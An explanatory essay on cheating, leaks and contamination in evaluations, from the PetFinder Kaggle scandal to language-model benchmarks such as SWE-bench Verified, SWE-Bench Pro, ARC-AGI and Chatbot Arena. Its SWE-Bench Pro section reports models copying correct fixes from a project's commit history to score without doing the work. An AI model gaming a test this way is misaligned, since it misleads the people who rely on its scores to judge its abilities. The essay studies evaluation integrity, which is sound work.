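PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, wanted to learn what makes a pet's profile appealing. Its *Updates On 28th Dec 2018* (2018) invited entrants to predict how quickly pets would find homes. The contest closed in March 2019, and PetFinder.my's *Updates On 10th Apr 2019* (2019) congratulated the winners from among 2,000 teams.

The first-place team, BestPetting, had collected the outcomes for pets in the hidden test set, probably from PetFinder.my's own website. It disguised them as random-looking row identifiers and hid the decoding steps in functions with generic names such as "process". Nobody noticed until PetFinder.my tried to use the winning entries. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth and volunteered to help, found the hidden answers about nine months after the contest closed, as Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption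 Contest Cheating Scandal* reports.

Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, and Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.43 without the cheat, enough for roughly 100th place. Vice also reports that the team used the stolen answers for only one pet in ten, to avoid suspicion. If each correct answer removes its share of the error, using that many would raise the score to only about 0.48, and reaching 0.912 would require the answers for about 85 per cent of the pets. One of these figures is probably wrong or describes only part of the test.

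Kaggle announced the disqualification on a Friday, apparently 10 January 2020. According to a note that the software company H2O.ai later added to Bhutani's *Takeaways from the World's largest Kaggle Grandmaster Panel* (2019), one panellist lost his job at the company and his title of Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank, on that date. Kaggle held this team member mainly responsible and banned him for life. He apologised, said he would return the $10,000 prize, and explained that it was "never about the money but rather about the Kaggle points", which count towards a public ranking.

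### Why rivals copy a leak

| Contest | Teams | Teams likely to have used the leak | What a rival needed to copy it | When entrants could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Network Challenge | 119 | 1 known | A copy of Flickr's network and a way to match accounts | Source of the data during the contest |
| Santander | 4,484 | At least several hundred | Published code | During the contest |
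| PetFinder | About 2,000 | 1 known | The outcomes, and willingness to cheat | About nine months after the close |

Leaks spread widely only in contests where entrants could copy the method easily and without breaking the rules. Secrecy limited the spread in the PetFinder contest, because a cheat who shares the method loses the advantage and risks exposure. In the Social Network Challenge, everyone who read the forum knew where the data came from, but using that knowledge took weeks of work and unusual expertise.

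Once a leak is public, competition makes it hard for teams to ignore. If 469 Santander teams used the pattern and no model built without it could match theirs, the best team that didn't use it could finish no higher than 470th. All the teams might have preferred a contest without the leak, but each could improve its own rank by using it, whatever the others did. The choice is even easier when the organiser has said the contest will continue.

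When all the top teams use the same leak, it no longer separates them. In the Santander contest, the scores in 36th and 469th place differed by only 0.07, while using the leak improved a score by about 0.9. The order among those teams may still have reflected skill, though partly skill at reassembling scrambled histories. Rank was very little help in judging whether they could predict better for the bank than teams that refused to use the leak.

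Kaggle encourages copying by rewarding entrants who publish useful code and take part in discussions. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) describes a chemistry contest in which the best public notebook (a shared document of runnable code) improved along much the same path as the leading entry but stayed behind it. Copying spread real methods in this contest without making the ranking unreliable. The first 37 places were the same on the public and private leaderboards.

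*TraceML* (2026) measured how common such reuse is. Of 4,465 notebook histories from Kaggle, 23.7 per cent had at least one version nearly identical to another notebook in the same contest, but only 8.2 per cent were labelled as copies. Counting only labelled copies would therefore miss many cases. The figures do not measure how fast a leak would spread, because some of the overlap comes from shared starter templates.

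Entrants can copy a leak without understanding it. In a Kaggle contest on predicting cryptocurrency prices, the host cancelled all submissions after some malpractice and issued new data. In *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, an entrant then described a public notebook that blended earlier submissions and scored about 0.95. By then 260 people had scores above 0.90. The entrant suspected that the flaw had survived in the new data but was not sure. If it had, anyone who ran the notebook benefited from the leak without having to find it.

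A flaw that few people know about may spread very little, even if it is easy to exploit. TechDator (2020) reports that a bug on Kaggle let users see their own private scores, possibly from November 2019 until Kaggle fixed it in December 2020. Kaggle had identified one person it believed had benefited.

### What organisers can change

Organisers can catch some leaks by checking the data before launch. A contest on Zindi, another data-science platform, began on 8 June 2026 with rows still sorted by answer, with all the zeros before all the ones. The next day, *Critical Data Leakage* (BigZ, 2026) publicly explained how to get a perfect score without a model. Shuffling the rows would have prevented this. For forecasting contests, *tsdataleaks* (2024) offers software that searches for series containing another series' hidden future values, which can happen when organisers build new series from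 pieces of old ones.

Organisers can also ask for code instead of predictions and run it on data entrants have never seen, as Kaggle now does in some contests. Entrants then can't label the test items by hand, study them for patterns or include them when calculating averages. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* makes a similar point about outsourced work, where modellers cannot leak test data they never receive.

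Requiring competitors to submit code is weak protection if the test items come from a public source, because the code can contain the answers. Narayanan and colleagues warned of this eight years before the PetFinder contest. They expected inspectors to catch an entry that relied wholly on stolen answers, but thought it would be very hard to detect a team that trained a complex model on some of them to close a small gap.

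New, unpublished test items prevent a program from relying on stored answers, but they don't fix a flaw in how the organiser prepares the data. A program could look for overlapping rows in a new Santander test set just as it did in the old one. To prevent this, the organiser would have to remove the overlap or show the program one customer's history at a time.

Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make winners publish their code, because its rules required only an open-source licence. Publication after the deadline would let rivals look for cheating without helping them copy during the contest. Agile Scientific's *No secret codes* reports that in a geology contest where every team had to submit its code in the open, other teams soon adopted the successful strategies.

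The strongest protection is to have competitors predict events that have not happened yet, as Numerai and the basketball contest do. But the organiser has to wait for the results, and many useful tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, involve no future event. This approach also does nothing to reduce the gambling that prizes for rank encourage.

Sculley and colleagues, in their 2025 position paper on AI competitions, argue that these defences make contests the best model for evaluating generative AI. They say contest organisers have had to plan for cheats, and the same precautions work against accidental leakage. They organise contests themselves, which gives them unusual experience but also an interest in the conclusion. PetFinder is a problem for their argument, because the cheat passed the contest's checks and was discovered only when the host tried to use the result. Their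 argument is most convincing for contests whose answers arrive after the deadline, since a language model cannot have been trained on those answers.

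## Language-model benchmarks: full scores, flawed tests and memorised answers

Most language-model benchmarks lack that protection. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, and developers quote their scores on the popular ones when they release a model. The same questions often stay in use for years. Many are public, so the questions or their answers can end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination.

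Scores often rise because models have become more capable, but some of the gain may come from memorised answers or from tricks that work only on the benchmark. The benchmark may also be close to saturation, so that it no longer separates the top models. All of this can be true of the same score. To tell these effects apart, researchers have looked at how closely the top scores cluster, which tasks models still fail, whether models can recite the answers, and how they do on new tasks.

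### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, taken mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each one, it compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the gap that chance could produce.

Let *s*₁ be the top score, *s*₅ the fifth and *n* the number of test items. The standard error of the gap is about

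SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^α),

and the saturation index is

exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Setting α to 1 gives the usual formula for the error in a difference between two independent percentages. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want size alone to make the largest ones look unsaturated. At that value, a test of 1,000 items is treated as if it had about 32.

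Suppose the best model scores 94 per cent on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 92. With α = 0.5, the standard error is 6.4 percentage points and the index is 0.91, which the study classes as very high saturation. With α = 1, the same scores give a standard error of 1.1 points and an index of 0.05, which the study classes as low.

In the study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, meaning high or very high saturation. This count depends heavily on α. The study sorts benchmarks into five bands of saturation, and only 18.3 per cent stayed in the same band when Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1. The order from most to least saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of the benchmarks' relative saturation than of how many are saturated.

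Even α = 1 may overstate the uncertainty, because the formula treats the two models' errors as independent. In practice, models tend to fail the same questions. If the two models in the example differed on only 40 questions, and the better one was right on 30 of those, the gap would be more than three times its standard error.

The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the top five models scored between 18 and 20 per cent on 1,000 items, the default index would be 0.96, higher than in the first example. Akhtar and colleagues call such a cluster stagnation and use the word saturation only for scores near a ceiling. But they take the best observed score as the ceiling, so the index doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation.

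Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than 60 months old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The sample may understate the effect of age, because the researchers left out benchmarks without up-to-date leaderboards and so probably missed some that saturated quickly and fell out of use. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, since a larger *n* lowers the index for any given gap.

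Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping test questions private. However, they counted only eight private benchmarks in one version of the paper and four in another, too few to reveal anything but a very large benefit. If models are improving, secrecy is unlikely to prevent saturation anyway, because better models score higher on private questions too. Secrecy can prevent memorisation, but the index does not measure that.

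### SWE-bench Verified from launch to 93.9 per cent

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Its tasks come from bug reports and change requests in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model receives one report or request, along with the project's code, and has to write a fix. The benchmark runs tests that the project's own programmers wrote. Some check that the fix works, and others check that it has not broken anything else. The model cannot see the tests, and its fix has to pass them all.

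Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. They flagged 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject a valid fix. The screening removed 68.3 per cent overall. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

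OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the new set and 16 per cent of the original. Its scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had done more than remove hard tasks. OpenAI already warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the material.

| Date | Score on SWE-bench Verified | Model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o |
| About August 2025 | 74.9% | Best at the time |
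| February 2026 | 80.9% | Best at the time |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview |

These scores are not strictly comparable, because they depend partly on the scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored between 2.7 and 28.3 per cent, depending on the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly when the research organisation retested the same models after upgrading its scaffold and test environment in February 2026. Some of the progress in the table may therefore come from the scaffolds. People who use the model with similar software still benefit, but the score becomes a less accurate measure of the model itself.

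The best score rose by about 42 points in the first year and by 6 in the next six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models had reached a limit or the tasks were flawed.

### The tasks that models kept failing

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

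In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the description did not mention. For one task, a solution had to contain a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra behaviour that was not in the description. One of these came from a code change that had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three even though the description given to the model mentioned only one. The other seven tasks had various problems.

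The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of all 500, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent contained errors. The true share may be higher, because the engineers did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those could have tests that accept bad fixes.

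The faults mattered more as models improved, although they were there from the start and so are not erosion. GPT-4o failed about 334 tasks at launch, and at most a quarter of those failures could have come from the 82 faulty tasks. By February 2026, the best model failed only about 96. If it had solved none of the faulty tasks, they would have made up 86 per cent of its failures. A model that solved every other task would have scored 83.6 per cent, so the benchmark could stop distinguishing between good models well before any model reached 100 per cent.

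Yet models passed tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, according to OpenAI. Two months after the audit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent, or about 470 tasks. Only 418 tasks were not listed as faulty, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones.

A model could do this by guessing an unstated requirement from the style of the surrounding code, as a good programmer sometimes can, or by recalling it from its training data. Alternatively, the engineers may have wrongly called some tasks impossible. The slowdown before February was not a hard limit, since Mythos Preview got past it, but its score does not show how it did so.

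### Evidence of memorised fixes

In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning suggests that it met an unstated requirement by using information about a later software release. The task came from Django, a popular tool for building websites, and its tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was missing from the description. The reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. A programmer fixing the problem at the time could not have known this, because that version did not exist yet. By the definition used for Kaggle contests, this is a leak, although wide knowledge of Django would help the model in ordinary work.

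OpenAI then looked for memorisation more systematically by having GPT-5 question models from three companies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns and could adapt its approach to the replies. Each model reproduced details of some tasks that it could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code of one fix after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the change and its line numbers.

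GPT-5 could see the correct fixes while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed the answers. OpenAI had a second model check the worst cases for this, and its staff reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite. It wrote that models did better on problems they had seen in training but gave no figure, so it is unclear how many points memorisation added to any model's score.

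Anthropic came to a more reassuring conclusion about Mythos Preview. *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), describes how a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution was memorised. Anthropic then removed suspicious solutions, using stricter and looser cut-offs, and recalculated the scores. Pass rates stayed stable, and Mythos Preview remained ahead at every cut-off. This is good evidence against large-scale copying but weaker evidence against subtler help, because a filter is more likely to catch a copied block of code than a remembered function name.

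Results on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which OpenAI had found less contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, can support either side. If memorisation explained Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, the lead should have been smaller on SWE-Bench Pro. In percentage points it was larger, at 24.4 compared with 13.1 on SWE-bench Verified, but Opus 4.6 had left less room for improvement on SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview failed 68 per cent fewer problems than Opus 4.6 on that benchmark and 52 per cent fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, so by this measure its lead was smaller on the less contaminated test.

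Researchers had reported signs of contamination in coding benchmarks before. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Models did better on problems that resembled their training data than on those that did not, with gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since the most common kinds of problem may also be the easiest.

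Contamination can happen without anyone chasing a score. Developers train on public code because it makes models better at programming, and that code includes the benchmark's answers. This is closer to erosion when developers know about the problem and leave the answers in because a high score helps to sell the model. There is no direct evidence that they did so here. However, Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned memorisation in footnotes to model launches in 2026 while still advertising scores from affected benchmarks.

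### Replacing SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark released by the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had searched for memorised answers and found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

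OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each task and found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken.

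Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that required details the task didn't state. OpenAI traced them to how the tasks had been made. The bug reports and tests came from programmers who could discuss a change with each other, and who wrote each test to check one particular solution. Some tests also let incomplete fixes pass.

The top model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes but not all, since they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The other passes would have to come from good guesses, prior knowledge or copying, unless the reviewers were too strict.

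The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because models had copied the correct fix from the project's commit history, a record of changes stored with the code. This is a clearer case of erosion than accidental contamination, because the models had found a way to score without doing the work. Such copying is also easy to prevent. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the bug report and cuts off internet access.

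Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73, and coming within a point of the leader, Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other benchmarks. It may have copied less than its rivals, or SWE-Bench Pro's faulty tests may have hurt it more. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but the size of the change shows how much one bad benchmark can affect a combined ranking.

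Datacurve had a reason to criticise SWE-Bench Pro, because it was launching a newer benchmark, DeepSWE. The audit it published alongside the launch in May covered only 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. According to the technology site Noqta, the audit found that the older benchmark graded about a third of attempts incorrectly. A larger review by OpenAI later found that a similar share of tasks were broken, though that is a different measure from the share of attempts graded incorrectly.

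Developers have also begun to report results on benchmarks that only they can see. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5. OpenAI published no results for rival models and no details of the tasks. Keeping a benchmark secret protects it from contamination but prevents outsiders from finding faults like those OpenAI found in public ones.

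Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail showing what reviewers checked, what they removed and how models score on the cleanest tasks. OpenAI's audits would fall short because the company did not publish its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore cannot exclude the faulty tasks and recalculate old scores, which would be the most direct way to learn whether the ranking was wrong.

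### ARC-AGI: reused puzzles and new versions

ARC-AGI tests whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first version, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that four contests since 2020 had used the same 100 hidden puzzles and had given entrants about 10,000 scores on them in total. Entrants could overfit by keeping the methods that happened to suit those puzzles, although the boosting attack would not work, because each answer is a whole grid and a random guess is almost never right. Scores on so few puzzles also vary by chance, with a standard error of 5 points for a score near 50 per cent.

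The reuse alone does not show how much overfitting occurred. To measure that, researchers would need to run the contest entries on new puzzles of the same difficulty, much as the ImageNet retest did with photographs. The later versions of ARC-AGI cannot be used for this because their designers made them harder.

Scores on the later versions rose fast. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) recorded a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

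ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

| Version | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
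|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | No separate figure | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% |

All the November scores in the table are for GPT-6.2 Astra. The perfect score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored almost 30 points lower on the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 79 per cent on the standard setup, well ahead of Astra. The adapted result shows what Astra can do with suitable software. The standard result is fairer for comparing the two models, though a single setup may still suit one model better than another. Astra has therefore reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 on the adapted setup, but the standard setup still separates the leading models.

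These gains are far too large to be luck. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because ARC Prize verifies scores on tasks that it does not publish. But developers can train models on the public examples and on similar puzzles that they invent. Such training would erode the benchmark's accuracy if it raised ARC-AGI scores without improving models' ability to learn other new rules. The rise from 3 to 95.8 per cent does not by itself show whether this has happened.

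The third version provides a partial check because its format was new. The low scores in March show that models could not yet handle it, whatever they had learned from the grids. Their rapid improvement afterwards could mean that they had become better at learning in general, or that developers had become faster at preparing models for a new format. Giving the November models a fourth kind of puzzle before any developer had seen an example would help distinguish between these explanations.

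These gains come so fast that any list of unsaturated benchmarks soon goes out of date. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure. A few months after their study appeared, the best model had little room left to improve on ARC-AGI-2.

### What new tasks show about real gains

The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the best evidence that models have really improved. It took place after Claude Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. According to *Section 6*, the model scored 97.6 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models and might have favoured their own company's work. But the third judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on 58 of 60 solutions, and a small bias could not explain a difference of 55 points.

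The competition also separated models that an older test could not. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 91.3 and 94.5 per cent. The saturation index for these results, calculated with the fourth-best score in place of the fifth, is 0.90 at the default setting and 0.21 with α = 1. The same four models scored between 42.3 and 97.6 per cent on the olympiad. Models with almost equal scores on a saturated test can therefore differ greatly elsewhere. The GPQA scores may still be accurate, because proofs and science questions call for different skills.

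Testing models on new questions sometimes shows that contamination had little effect on their scores. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in its own training data. It then tested models on rewritten questions that it had kept separate from that data. Every model did slightly better on these, with Mythos Preview rising from 83.2 to 85.1 per cent, whereas reliance on memorised answers would probably have lowered the scores. The rewritten questions may have been a little easier, which could hide a small effect. Anthropic left results for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that combines images and text, out of the system card because it could not easily write variants of equal difficulty.

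New coding benchmarks also try to avoid the faults of the SWE-bench family. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks, covering 87 projects, that working engineers wrote for the benchmark. The marking program had to give full marks to a correct solution and none to untouched code. For nearly half of the tasks, it also had to score a set of trial answers correctly, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate cheats. Pigott published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

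Seven leading models scored between about 32 and 67 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3 and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7, though the difference was not statistically significant. The wide spread shows that the benchmark can still separate strong models from weaker ones. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models and gave partial credit for incomplete work. Choosing tasks this way also exaggerates later progress, because models will have failed some of them by bad luck and would do better on a second try without having improved.

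Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on private code licensed from companies, which the models are unlikely to have seen. The best combination of model and software, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, completed the task in 38.8 per cent of its attempts. Specific Labs scored 640 attempts in all, but on only ten tasks. Repeating a task makes the score for that task more precise but does not make the set more representative of programming work, so a different ten tasks might have produced a very different result.

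Epoch AI tried the newest models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index may still rank models correctly, because the best model in a fast-improving field can fall short of a fixed standard. But employers cannot treat a top benchmark score as proof that a model is ready to do a particular job.

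## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It has no fixed set of questions and answers for a model to memorise. A visitor to the website types a prompt, receives answers from two models that the site has chosen, and votes before the site reveals the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four choices: the first answer is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad.

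The votes are a proxy for how useful the models are. Arena describes its mission as evaluation "grounded in real-world uses", but a visitor can vote after a quick read without checking whether either answer is correct. The ranking soon mattered a great deal to AI companies. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 people were using it to judge billions of dollars of investment.

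### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, π, and sets the chance that A beats B at π_A / (π_A + π_B). Ratings are these strengths on a logarithmic scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. If the ratings are *R*_A and *R*_B, then

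P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. On 23 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488 (凤凰网, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). This 39-point gap gives Gemini a 56 per cent chance of winning a vote between the two, excluding ties. A 100-point gap would give it a 64 per cent chance.

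The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, so that a win over the same opponent means the same in 2024 as in 2026.

### Why it looked hard to game

Visitors keep submitting new prompts. Arena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024, and Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of prompts are new in the long run. Arena has no answer key to leak, and any one person's votes count for little among the more than 10 million cast by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

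Some prompts still repeat from month to month. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3 per cent of the prompts they had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A company that collects prompts can therefore see a small part of the next month's test in advance. It can also raise its rating without the exact prompts by learning what voters like, because their tastes change much more slowly than their questions.

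### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies tested several variants of a model on Arena under false names, then published only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. They attributed variants to companies by asking each variant who made it, so some attributions may be wrong.

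Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began investigating after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. Cohere therefore had an interest in the outcome, but the statistical problem is real regardless.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and random variation in the votes gives each rating a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 20 points better than it is. In the November 2026 standings, 20 points separated first place from somewhere between fourth and seventh.

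An error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. When two models are evenly matched, the standard error of a rating after *n* votes is roughly 347/√*n* points, ignoring ties and errors in the opponents' ratings. The standard error is therefore about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, and about 6 after 3,000.

In practice the variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. The table shows the results of applying the earlier model of selection to 27 variants, again with a rating error of 10 points.

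| True spread of variants (SD) | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

"Real" here means only that voters truly prefer the variant, which may not be the best one for a company's customers.

Singh and colleagues found in a simulation that testing 20 variants gained about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points from 10. Arena objected that these numbers depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to what luck alone would produce, since the formula above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than voting noise would produce, so most of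 the gain would have to come from real differences in popularity.

Cohere also ran a live test by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. They received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not meaningfully different. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two identical copies' scores still gains about 6 points on average from noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real preference among voters.

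Arena's better argument is that the inflation from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model wins a private test with 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more after release, the test votes make up a third of the total, and a 22-point inflation falls to about 7 points. However, companies advertise their ratings at launch, when the inflation is largest. New votes also don't remove the advantage of having picked the variant that voters like most.

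Arena does not regard that advantage as a problem. In a public reply to the study, quoted by The Decoder, it called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies adapt their models to millions of people's preferences. Whether this makes the ranking less accurate depends on the goal. Choosing the most popular variant helps a company please people who compare two answers on a website, but it leads to useful and correct answers only as far as voters can recognise them.

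The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspected that only some companies knew they could test several at once. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Even if everyone knew the rule, it would favour large companies, which have more variants to test.

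### Unequal shares of the data

Each comparison also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to it, and the votes are similar to the comparisons developers use to train reward models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 per cent. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent.

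Arena replied that open models had 40.9 per cent of the comparisons, and that critics who put the figure at 8.8 per cent had left out models such as Llama. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent, and their two open categories add up to 38.6 per cent. Arena did not deny that it shows some models more often, and said it favours the best ones to give visitors better answers.

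To estimate how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
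| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Arena objected that no people voted in the experiment, so it didn't directly measure Arena ratings. ArenaHard's rankings had a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's, but the match may not hold for models trained on Arena data, so the experiment makes a large advantage plausible without measuring it. MMLU is also a narrow check, because training on conversations could improve a model's everyday answers without teaching it more facts.

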